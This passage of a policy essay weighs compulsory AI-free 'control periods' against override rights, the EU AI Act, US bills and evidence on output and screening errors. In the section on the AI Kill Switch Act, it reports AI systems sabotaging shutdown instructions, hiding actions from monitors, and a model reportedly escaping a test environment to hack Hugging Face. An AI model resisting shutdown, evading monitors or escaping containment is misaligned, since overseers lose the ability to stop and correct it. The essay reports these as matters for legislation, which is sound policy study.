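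### Voluntary schemes and compulsory AI use

The No AI Fridays campaign mainly aims to keep programmers' skills from fading, but it also appeals to autonomy. It argues that programmers who leave decisions to an assistant stop noticing the trade-offs, and that a day without it lets them check whether its choices still suit their own preferences and style. The campaign asks participants to read the documentation themselves and resist taking "a peek or two" at the assistant. Teams may add more days. The campaign also argues that if AI saves as much time as people say, they can spare one day a week without it, although that could mean giving up a fifth of the gains. It tells employees to send their boss the link and ask for permission, so programmers can't take part if their boss refuses.

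Large employers have mostly tried measures other than working hours without AI. Лубнина reported in October 2026 that Dropbox's leaders had gone on "analogue" retreats, with breathing exercises and no phones or laptops. The property company JLL opened a "brain hall" in Singapore in 2025, with special lighting and panels for training eyesight, and its staff reportedly concentrated better. Fischer, another property firm, ran a three-month programme with the University of Texas at Dallas and noticed more engagement and creativity. Neither result shows that employees had more control over their work, and none of the schemes gave ordinary staff AI-free hours. The Dropbox retreats came closest, but they were for leaders, who already have the most say in how they work.

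Some employers require staff to log a certain amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Research co-written by Arvind Karunakaran, who studies management at Stanford University, found that such mandates may raise productivity at first but later leave employees feeling devalued, and that people then find ways to meet the requirement mindlessly. In a report by Gallup and the non-profit Jobs for the Future, more than half of employees said they had less say than they wanted over new technology at work.

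An employee with a weekly token quota could still take Friday off from AI by using more tokens on Thursday, but a voluntary opt-out offers very little to workers whose workload is too heavy to finish without AI. *The Right Against AI*, an essay on the blog Coding Utopia, describes a marketing worker who would like to use AI less but has to produce more blog posts than anyone could write without it. The No Sloptober challenge allows people in her position, who use AI "under duress" to keep their jobs, to adjust it as needed.

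The essay proposes that employers should not be able to dismiss anyone for refusing AI, and that they should base quotas on what an unassisted person could do in the same time. These rules would make Pele's ban on sanctions somewhat more concrete. The essayist concedes that many workers might use AI anyway to protect their position, which would make the choice an illusion. Workers might also struggle to tell whether they had opted out, because Google's products and many code editors now have AI built in.

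Refusing AI can help other people refuse it too. In a piece on the website of the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) at the University of Colorado, the writer describes declining facial recognition at US airports every time, partly to make refusal easier for others. This works best where refusing takes a traveller only a minute or so, and it is a lot to ask of someone who might lose a promotion by refusing.

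### The paternalism objection

If voluntary schemes are weak, the alternative is to make AI-free time compulsory. The objection is that this would be paternalistic, because it restricts adults for their own good. This is awkward for people who argue from autonomy, because a programmer who has thought about the matter and wants to use her assistant on Fridays would lose that choice if Fridays had to be AI-free. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* cites reactance theory, the idea that people respond badly when they sense a threat to their autonomy, as a reason for care in designing AI systems. A ban on using AI could provoke the same reaction.

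The objection does not apply to Pele's right to opt out, which nobody has to use. It is also weak when the purpose is to protect other people. If a hospital makes its doctors practise without AI so that they can treat patients during an outage, it restricts the doctors mainly for the patients' sake.

One reply is that people may choose to bind themselves in advance. For example, Oh and colleagues offered AI-blocking browser extensions to participants who found it hard to abstain. Someone who installs a blocker on Monday is deciding for Friday, when she may be tired and tempted. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper that treats heavy AI use as a possible addiction, recommends abstaining as the main remedy. It also notes that free versions of AI assistants already stop responding for several hours once a user reaches a limit. Those pauses can come mid-task and are not control periods, but they suggest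 that providers could let users schedule a lockout. This reply justifies offering people such a tool, but not imposing it on those who haven't asked for it.

Another reply is that people may need a common rule because no one can stop alone. A participant in the Korean study said of using language models that "you're the only one losing out if you don't". Two analysts competing for a promotion, for example, might both want AI-free Fridays. If only one abstains, she falls behind, so both use AI every Friday. A rule that covers both gives each what she wanted without overriding her view of her own good.

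This is the best argument for compulsion, but it depends on what the analysts want. If one of them would rather use AI all week, the rule benefits her colleague but makes her worse off. An employer could ask staff before adopting the rule. A government could forbid employers to require or reward AI use during certain hours. An analyst who wanted AI on Fridays could still use it, but her colleague would again feel some pressure to use it too if the extra work impressed their manager.

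A more troubling reply is that people's preferences are not a reliable guide. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which a person freely consents to an AI system's use of her data and so narrows her later choices in ways she could not have foreseen. Delegating decisions might have a similar effect, and preference inversion would explain why the people who had lost the most did not complain. But this reasoning could be used to dismiss any objection to AI-free time as a symptom of dependence. The three conditions for preference inversion offer some protection against this, because they require testing whether a person can still do the task and finding out whether she denies the loss. A law that applied to everyone could not make those checks. At most, the theory supports offering people tests without AI, so that they can find out what they have lost and decide for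 themselves.

### People who depend on AI as an assistive or medical device

For some people, a period without AI would mean less control, so the autonomy argument counts against requiring it in their case. A blind person might use AI to describe photographs and read printed letters, and a deaf person might follow meetings through automatic captions. If their employer switched these tools off every Wednesday morning, they would have to rely on colleagues or miss part of the work.

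Under the theory of gradual surrender, these people are not victims of preference inversion. A man blind from birth prefers to use the image-description tool and cannot do the task without it, but he has no loss to deny because he never lost an ability by delegating. Someone who is losing her sight is a less simple case, but she cannot read a letter because of her eyes, not the AI, and practicing without the tool would not restore that ability.

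Pele's opt-out creates no difficulty for people who need an AI tool, because they can choose not to use it. His fourth article might, because it names health as a sensitive area and children as a group to protect. A careless version could restrict a medical device or the software a disabled child uses to speak. No Sloptober exempts translation tools because they help people take part in a language that is not their own. The same reasoning would cover captions and image descriptions.

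Disabled people may still want limits on AI. *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group* (2026) suggests that researchers consider spending 10% of their time on areas where AI could help, which is the opposite of setting aside time without it. Yet one member of the group, who builds tools with AI, once burned out after working with it for hours, and warned of the risks of having no boundaries on when to stop. An exemption from AI-free periods should therefore let people take part if they wish.

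An exemption that required proof of disability would make people disclose their condition to an employer to keep a tool they need. A rule could instead require people to switch off only the AI that makes or recommends the decisions they are meant to make themselves. A blind loan officer would keep the software that reads payslips aloud but lose the system that recommends whether to lend. This works less well when the same tool both helps someone read and influences their decision. If an officer with dyslexia uses AI to summarise long files, the AI helps her read but also selects what she sees. She is probably the best judge of whether she has more control with or without it.

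Medical devices are harder to divide in this way, because some of them help people by making decisions. Some insulin pumps adjust the dose automatically from a sensor's readings. A person with diabetes could measure her blood sugar and choose each dose herself, but this would distract her from the rest of her life and might put her at risk. She has good reason to learn how to manage if the pump fails, and she can do that with a nurse at a time that suits her. A compulsory hour without the pump would give her control over her insulin but leave her less free to decide how to spend her day.

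## The case for override at any time instead of fixed hours

People who favour override argue that humans should be able to take control when risk or need arises, rather than at set times. Suppose a faulty update makes a bank's lending system refuse creditworthy applicants from Thursday morning. If loan officers could take over only during a control period on Wednesday mornings, the refusals would continue for almost a week. A four-hour weekly control period covers only about 2% of the running time of a system that answers applications day and night, so for the rest of the week applicants depend on someone being able to step in when something goes wrong.

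A control period can also put people in charge when they aren't needed. On most Wednesdays the system would be working well, but the officers would still decide every file, however simple. In *Why AI Needs Brakes Before It Can Go Faster*, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky (2026) recommends matching controls to risk, so that a tool that summarises public reports has lighter controls than an AI agent that changes a company's live software. He warns that if a company treats every use as equally dangerous, employees will start to bypass the official systems.

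### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act also ties control to risk. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them during use. The high-risk category includes systems that assess credit, as the National Law Review notes, along with many used in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. According to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal analysis of the Act, oversight under Article 14 means that people can:

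- understand what the system can and cannot do
- monitor its operation
- detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it

The last two items are forms of override. The first five are abilities a person needs to use an override well. A provider can support these abilities through design but cannot give them to the loan officer.

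The EU AI Act requires human oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It prescribes a human in the loop for only one use, remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires deployers, such as a bank, to use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the Act does not explicitly require deployers to have a person oversee the system. Read literally, Article 26 might only specify who should oversee the system if the bank chooses to have oversight. *In Principle* rejects this reading because the provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures and the deployer must follow those instructions. The argument is convincing, although it is weaker where a careless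 provider has left the measures out. Neither article mentions hours of practice.

Earlier European policy papers considered other ways to make human control depend on need. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace Article 14 to an expert group whose guidelines allowed intensive testing to make up for weaker human supervision. A European Commission white paper then suggested that a system could hand a decision to a person when it reached a limit its designers had set.

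The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the bank's. For high-risk AI built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The Act no longer directly covers machinery, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, but the Commission can add AI safety requirements under separate machinery rules.

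### Who holds the override in American bills

American legislators disagree about who should be able to override an AI system and how much work that person must do first. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) sorts recent human-in-the-loop bills and laws into four groups.

The weakest rules require only some human review. A 2025 Virginia law, for example, bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement". Under some bills, a business doesn't have to disclose that it used AI if a human reviewed the document in any way, so a quick glance could be enough.

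A second group of proposals would put workers in charge of the technology, often with a right to "reject, modify, and override" its output. The proposed federal Right to Override Act of 2025 would let healthcare workers overrule a decision-support system if they judged this best for the patient. A California bill would give people who work in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to overrule an AI model. An earlier version also banned performance targets that might push them to accept the model's advice. The ban addressed a real weakness in override rights, which is that workers may not have time to use them well. For example, a loan officer with a daily quota of 60 files may be too rushed to work out when she should override the system.

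Bills in the third group require people to make their own assessment. Under one California bill, a manager who used an algorithm's recommendation when firing someone would also have to gather independent evidence about that worker. Bills in the fourth group reserve whole tasks for people. An Illinois bill would bar AI from tasks including nursing assessments, care plans and triage.

These last two groups would give people regular practice without fixing any hours. A nurse who must assess every patient herself does so whenever a patient needs it. But she never gets the AI's help with that task, whereas a control period would let her use the AI for most of the week.

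The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would place the override with the company that provides the AI system, much further from the workplace. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

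The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident could be unintended behaviour that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage. It could also be sabotage of a shutdown instruction or an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, so the department would not always have to wait for harm. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

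In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors said that the bill addresses a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That claim is doubtful because, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others, while the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

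A stronger power to switch AI off also increases the need for people who can do the work well without it, because a shutdown order would itself cause an outage. Every bank that used the system would lose it at the same time, and none of them would have chosen when. The bill directs the department to consider measures such as moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Where neither exists, people would have to do the work or it would stop.

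### Intervenability

An emergency stop is a crude form of override because it ends the system's work and someone then has to restart it, so people may avoid using it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes a less drastic kind, which changes the system's behaviour for a limited time or a single case.

One of his examples is the brake assistant in a truck. When a car joins the motorway just ahead, the assistant may brake when the driver does not want it to. Some drivers switch it off in these situations and then forget to switch it on again, which increases the risk of a crash. An intervention button would instead suspend the assistant for a preset time, after which it would come back on and alert the driver.

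Herrmann describes six levels of intervention, ordered by the mental effort they require. The loan-desk examples here illustrate how the levels might apply to a bank.

| Level | What the person does | Herrmann's example | At the loan desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system until a time slot expires or the situation changes | Automatic parking stops until some children have passed | The officer pauses lending decisions for an hour during a data fault |
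| 2 | Takes detailed control, or changes one decision | A driver takes over until the car has passed a construction site | She reverses one refusal |
| 3 | Changes data, limits or rules temporarily | A driver reduces the car's speed in a scenic landscape | She counts seasonal income for one applicant |
| 4 | Changes them to explore the effect | A user raises an alarm threshold to see whether this avoids a needless alarm | She raises the stated income to see whether the answer changes |
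| 5 | Changes them for a future period or type of case | A user reduces automatic watering for some days | She sends all applications from a flooded town to officers for a month |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes, allowing for side effects | A user delays several energy-hungry processes until the sun is back | She holds a couple's mortgage and car loan until the bank settles a question that affects both |

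A level 1 interruption is like a control period in that the system is off for a set time and then returns. But a person starts the interruption because of something she has noticed, and she may wait instead of doing the system's work.

Herrmann intends interventions to be exceptional. If a driver presses the button at every motorway entrance, he would have someone reconfigure the assistant. He expects people to learn on the job by reflecting on why they had to intervene, but each successful reconfiguration removes an occasion to learn. He based the six levels on a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them on users.

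### Algorithmic resignation

Intervenability requires a person to notice that something is wrong. In *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, Bhatt and Sargeant (2024) avoid this requirement through algorithmic resignation, in which the organisation decides in advance when the AI will withdraw and leave the decision to an unaided person.

The system's own performance may trigger human control. If the lending system receives an application unlike those in its training data, or its confidence falls below a threshold, the bank could hide its recommendation and send the file to an officer. This works only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how likely it is to be right. Otherwise it may be confident when it is wrong, and the bank would not send those files to an officer.

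The user's expertise is another possible trigger. Junior doctors may benefit more from assistance than senior ones, although an overconfident senior doctor may need a nudge to look at the AI's prediction. An organisation can also withdraw AI for legal or professional reasons. For example, a law firm might let paralegals use a chatbot for routine tasks but bar its lawyers from using it to advise clients.

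Bhatt and Sargeant accept that a complete withdrawal is sometimes too strong, or could amount to unequal treatment of staff. A warning that the system is uncertain may then be enough. They also acknowledge that the people who set the rules may have conflicting interests. A hospital may want more AI for efficiency, while an insurer worries about the cost of overuse.

Algorithmic resignation is closer to a control period than the other designs are, because the organisation sets the rule beforehand and a person does the work without AI. But the AI withdraws when a condition is met instead of at a fixed time. A bank could add time as another condition, so that the system also withdrew on Wednesday mornings.

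### Informed approval

In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, considered a future in which AI systems do what people intend but outperform them at nearly every job. Companies, armies and governments would have strong incentives to hand more and more decisions to these systems. He proposed that an AI system should have to ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as firing someone or making a large payment.

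To approve an action, the person would have to understand the reasons for it and its benefits and drawbacks. Just clicking "OK" would not count. The AI might need to teach her the background and even quiz her. Before selling a bank's entire portfolio of farm loans, for instance, the AI might have to explain how it had estimated the risk of drought, then check that the manager understood what the bank would lose if the estimate was wrong.

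Schulman thought developers could start on this now, partly because an assistant that asks before it spends money or shares a password is harder to trick. But he called the idea "deeply flawed in its own ways". People would want to remove the requirement because it slows everything down. He was more worried that regulators would face pressure to expand it to protect jobs. His example was the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

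Another weakness is that the AI enforces the rule itself. It must recognise which actions are consequential, and it supplies both the lesson and the quiz. The manager could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the drought, because she learned about it from the system she is supposed to check. The University of York paper's condition that an overseer needs some knowledge from elsewhere therefore matters here. An independent adviser, or a quiz written by someone outside the system, would help.

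### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has adopted much of this view for its own models. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, its AI division had already argued for AI that works "within limits" over highly autonomous systems. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft code of conduct that should guide the development of its models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the division, described the code as a constitution of sorts.

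Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI ranks human control above a system's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. In October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, The Next Web reported.

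Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is evidence of what the company wants, not of how its models behave. Even if a model always accepted shutdown, a person would still have to decide when to shut it down. Such a model would also make control periods easier to run, since a bank cannot keep its Wednesday mornings free of AI unless it can reliably turn the system off.

### Whether people can still use their override

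Defenders of fixed periods reply that an override is of little use to someone who has lost the skill or attention to use it. To reverse a bad refusal, the loan officer has to notice it and know enough about lending to see why it is bad. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the best automated checker keeps the least of this skill, and the out-of-the-loop problem can hamper even a skilled officer.

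An unused override is also hard to interpret. If an officer reverses none of the system's decisions in a month, the system may have made no mistakes, or she may have stopped checking. A control period starts at a scheduled time, such as nine on Wednesday, whether or not she has noticed a problem.

The three designs deal with only part of this problem. When the system is uncertain, algorithmic resignation spares the officer from having to notice an error, but it gives her the files that are hardest for it. If she decides only those, she may lose her sense of what an ordinary application looks like. Informed approval gets her attention for a large decision but gives her no practice in making one herself.

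An override can even leave its holder worse off if she takes the blame for failures she could not realistically have prevented. Khan cites Madeleine Elish's term for such a person, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bhatt and Sargeant describe a 2023 case in which jurors found that Tesla's Autopilot was not at fault for a fatal accident, because the company had told drivers to keep full control of the car. Bhatt and Sargeant warn that even partial automation can make people complacent, and an instruction to stay in control does not prevent that. One California bill would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, which would be fairer to them but would not make their overrides more effective.

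### Testing competence directly

Supporters of override can answer that an organisation should test people's competence instead of assuming that a certain number of hours will ensure it. Some officers might keep their skills with very little practice, while others could spend every Wednesday on easy files and still miss a forged payslip. A test would distinguish between them and give a bank better evidence of competence under Article 26 than a timesheet would.

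Schulman's quiz would show whether a manager had understood an explanation, but not whether she could have found the problem without one, as an officer must when the system is wrong and gives no warning. Gan and Gan's method of planting known errors comes closer to testing that ability. The bank could also test officers' attention by slipping faulty recommendations into an ordinary day's work without telling them which ones, provided that it caught any planted mistakes before they reached an applicant.

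Testing officers is a good reply to the claim that everyone needs the same fixed hours, but a weaker one to the claim that people need practice, because a test measures skill without restoring it. An officer who fails the test still has to regain her skill, and the system may go down before she does.

A bank could let its loan officers override its AI system at any time and use fixed hours to make up any shortfall in their practice. The system would leave uncertain files to the officers and need their informed approval for very large loans. The bank would regularly test how well the officers decide files unaided and use the results to set a minimum amount of practice. If the minimum were 40 unaided files a month and an officer had already decided 28, because the system left them to her or she took over, she would decide the other 12 during fixed hours. As the system improved, it would leave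 her fewer files and she would have less reason to take over, so she would do more of the 40 during fixed hours.

Herrmann's timed interruption would be a convenient way to run those hours. The system would stay active in the background and resume control automatically when the time was up. He also allows for the system to end a human intervention early if the intervention might lead to danger. At the bank, the system could take over when an officer was about to approve a forged payslip, which would protect the bank from the mistakes of an officer who was out of practice.

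A safeguard that lets the AI override the person during control periods would suit people who want those periods for the sake of skill. People who want them for autonomy have reason to object, because the person was supposed to be in control during those hours. Good test results would not persuade them either, because their case does not depend on skill.

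## The case against: lost output and worse decisions

Some critics oppose compulsory control periods because the periods would harm people who depend on the work. Suppose a bank's AI system judges loan applications better than its loan officers do, and the bank must turn it off every Wednesday morning. Some applicants would then get worse decisions than the system would have made. The officers would get practice, but those applicants would benefit from it only if they applied again during an outage.

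### A duty to automate

The law professor Orly Lobel (2024) observes in *Automation Rights* that lawmakers insist most firmly on a human in the loop where the stakes are highest, as in medicine and transport, although she thinks AI has already proved effective there. She argues for a legal right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, where it outperforms people. In some circumstances, the law would prohibit human intervention. Under her proposal, an applicant whose file came up during a bank's period of human control could insist that the bank turn its system back on.

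One of her examples is a 2023 California bill that would have required a human safety operator in every self-driving truck. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel agrees with the first veto because she thinks that self-driving trucks improve safety and that a trucker's override could reduce it. Supporters of the bill also wanted to protect the jobs of the state's 60,000 truckers. She considers job losses a serious but separate problem that governments should address through retraining, taxation and welfare. By her standard, a government that wanted control periods mainly to preserve jobs should not defend them as a safety measure.

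To support automated driving, she cites a government figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. That figure doesn't show how many crashes automation would prevent, because an automated truck can make mistakes that a driver would not. Her example from aviation is better. At high altitude, aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on, so pilots give up the controls where a small error could be disastrous. Defenders of control periods can accept this rule because it leaves pilots free to practise flying by hand lower down.

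Lobel wants lawmakers to compare AI with people on performance, scale and access, explainability, detection of failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. She fairly complains that they usually examine only the AI's failures. A bank that worries about its system's wrong refusals should also count its officers'. But the officers' current performance is a poor guide to how they'll perform after the system has done their work for five years. If a duty to automate erodes their skill, the comparison that justified the duty will be out of date.

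She also cites experiments in which patients accepted worse care to have a human decision-maker, a preference she considers irrational. Defenders could use this preference to decide whose cases people practise on. The bank could tell applicants how often its officers and its system make mistakes, then have officers spend Wednesday mornings on the files of those who still want a human decision. Nobody would bear a risk they hadn't chosen, but the volunteers' files might not include the difficult cases officers need to see.

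### The cost in output

Suppose AI multiplies a worker's output per hour by s, and she spends a share f of her time without it. If she produces 1 unit an hour unaided, she produces s units an hour with AI. With a control period, she averages f + (1 − f)s. Compared with using AI all the time, her output falls by

f(1 − 1/s)

For one day in five, as in No AI Fridays, f is 0.2.

| AI multiplies output by | Average output with one day in five unaided | Output lost | Rise needed on the other four days to break even |
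|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 18% | 22.5% |

The loss approaches 20% as AI improves but never reaches it, because the worker still produces something on Fridays. AI adds s − 1 units an hour, and she forgoes that gain for a fifth of her hours, so the share of AI's gain she gives up is always f, whether s is 1.3 or 10.

The formula assumes that all AI work stops during the control period. A programmer might instead write code by hand while AI agents work on other tasks. If the agents produced as much as she did by hand, the loss at s = 3 would be 6.7% instead of 13.3%. Some people already work this way. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed seven of its staff's sessions with a coding agent and found that the person who saved the most time ran more than two agents at once on average. But someone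 has to assign the agents' tasks and check their results, so the programmer would either interrupt her control period or have a backlog of unchecked code on Monday.

Time without AI also saves usage fees. If a programmer produces $1,000 of work a day with AI at s = 1.3, she produces about $769 without it. If her AI use costs $50 a day, her employer loses $181 on a Friday without AI rather than $231. The saving can be much larger for heavy users. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) quotes an estimate from Fortune that one employee's AI use could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million in 30 days.

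The formula also leaves out the later benefits of skill. Some may appear on ordinary days, as when a programmer who still writes tests by hand recognises a misleading one. The last column of the table shows how large that everyday benefit would have to be to offset the loss from the control period. The other benefits come during outages and are small if measured only in output. An AI system that is down 1% of the time can reduce a firm's output by about 1% at most, even if its staff can do nothing without it, and that is much less than 4.6%. A firm with rare outages therefore needs another reason to keep its staff in practice, such as the harm they could prevent by catching a dangerous error while the system is down.

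### How much AI multiplies output

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites field experiments that found moderate gains from earlier AI tools, averaging 14–15% for customer-support agents and 26% for software developers. Novice support agents gained 34%, so a control period would reduce beginners' output the most, though they may also have the most to learn from it.

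Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft engineers who began using coding agents in early 2026. They estimated that adopters merged 24% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) than they would have without the agents, based on the output of coworkers who never adopted them. The gain lasted throughout the four-month study. A day without any AI would also take away the simpler AI tools these engineers already had, so the full value of AI tools may be higher than this estimate.

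The same study suggests that the fifth day of AI use might matter more than the formula implies. Compared with weeks when they didn't use the agents, engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used them on three days, and 50% more when they used them on at least five. If every day contributed equally, five days would add only 25%. But engineers may use agents more in weeks when they have many easy changes to make, and some of the five-day weeks probably included weekend work. Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe the pattern as an association and don't claim it proves that more use caused more output.

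AI does not always save time. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task, and tasks took 19% longer with it. At that rate, working one day a week without AI would have raised weekly output by about 4%. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

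METR believes the later experiment probably underestimates the benefit of AI, because some developers refused to take part when they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. If workers put such tasks off until Monday, much as one participant in the Korean study did, an AI-free Friday would reduce output less but also give them less practice.

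People's own estimates are higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The difference may arise because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR warns that even the lower figures may be too high, since developers in its first trial greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

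AI companies may have the largest gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate how much this increased research output. In the model, if coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, total output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8. His final estimate was about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. This could be too high if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or too low if AI also helps with the rest of the job. Anthropic's staff estimated that their own output had increased by a factor of 4.

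| Evidence | Value of s | Output lost with one day in five unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers, early 2025 (METR) | 0.84 | None; a gain of 3.8% |
| Customer-support agents | 1.14–1.15 | 2.5–2.6% |
| Microsoft engineers (Murphy-Hill and colleagues) | 1.24 | 3.9% |
| Software developers, field experiments | 1.26 | 4.1% |
| Technical workers, self-reported value (METR) | 1.4–2 | 5.7–10% |
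| Anthropic researchers (Kwa) | 2.5 | 12% |
| Technical workers, self-reported speed (METR) | 3 | 13.3% |

A loss of 3% to 10% therefore seems realistic for most of the jobs studied, with larger losses at companies that use AI most intensively. These figures date from mid-2026 or earlier, and models have improved since, so the loss may now be larger. But merged code measures volume, and some of it creates work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data on 22,000 developers whose output rose with AI while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request rose several times faster. Defenders can argue that a firm that subtracted this extra work and these failures would find a lower s, and so would lose less output from an AI-free Friday.

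### The cost in errors

Lower output mostly hurts the employer, but worse decisions can hurt people who had no say. The MASAI trial, which tested AI in Swedish breast-cancer screening, provides good evidence of how large this harm could be. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, radiologists read the mammograms without AI, using standard double reading. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

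*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44.2% less reading to do. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had narrowly missed statistical significance, but the full result was clear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues then reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Healthy women were equally likely to get a correct all-clear in both groups.

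If a programme screened 100,000 women a year and turned its AI off for a fifth of them, then at the trial's rates it would find 28 fewer cancers at screening each year than if it used AI for everyone. Its radiologists would also do about 16% more reading.

Some of those 28 women would be no worse off. Gommers and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 20,000 women screened without AI, that difference would amount to about four extra interval cancers. The other cancers might be found at the next screening, perhaps at a later stage, or never cause harm.

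Over-detection means finding harmless cancers, and it can lead to unnecessary treatment. It makes the benefit of extra detections hard to judge in the Danish results in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. With AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, and the share of small tumours rose from 36.6% to 44.9%. Finding a small tumour may save a woman's life or lead her to have treatment she didn't need. The fall in false alarms, from 2.39% to 1.63%, is easier to interpret. At those rates, screening 20,000 women with AI would produce about 150 fewer false alarms.

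Radiologists' need for practice in case the AI fails doesn't justify leaving a fifth of these women without AI. Suppose that reading a fifth of mammograms unaided keeps radiologists as good as those in MASAI's control group, and that without this practice they would find no cancers. The AI would still have to be down more than 5% of the time for the practice to lead to more cancers being found than missed. If radiologists without practice could find half as many cancers as those with it, the AI would have to be down more than 10% of the time. A screening programme can also postpone appointments during an outage.

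Defenders of control periods have better options. Radiologists could practise on old mammograms with known outcomes, or read new ones unaided and check the AI's opinion before anyone tells the patient the result. Checking would keep most of the extra detection but not the reduction in reading, and it wouldn't strictly be a control period because the AI would influence the decision. The period could also be shorter, if radiologists need only a little practice. Reading 5% of mammograms without AI would mean finding 7 fewer cancers, and under the first assumption above, the AI would have to be down only 1.4% of the time for the practice to make up for those missed cancers.

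At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports giving radiologists AI but not removing the radiologists. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing Lobel's proposal to exclude people. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, close enough to count as no worse, and one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many. These results support requiring the use of AI more than they support banning human involvement.

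### People and AI together

Breast screening may be unusually favourable to combining people with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

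People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with an experiment in which people used the same kind of AI help to detect fake hotel reviews and classify birds. The last two rows of this table apply that experiment's accuracy rates to a five-day week with a control period.

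| Arrangement | Fake hotel reviews | Bird images |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Person and AI together | 69% | 90% |
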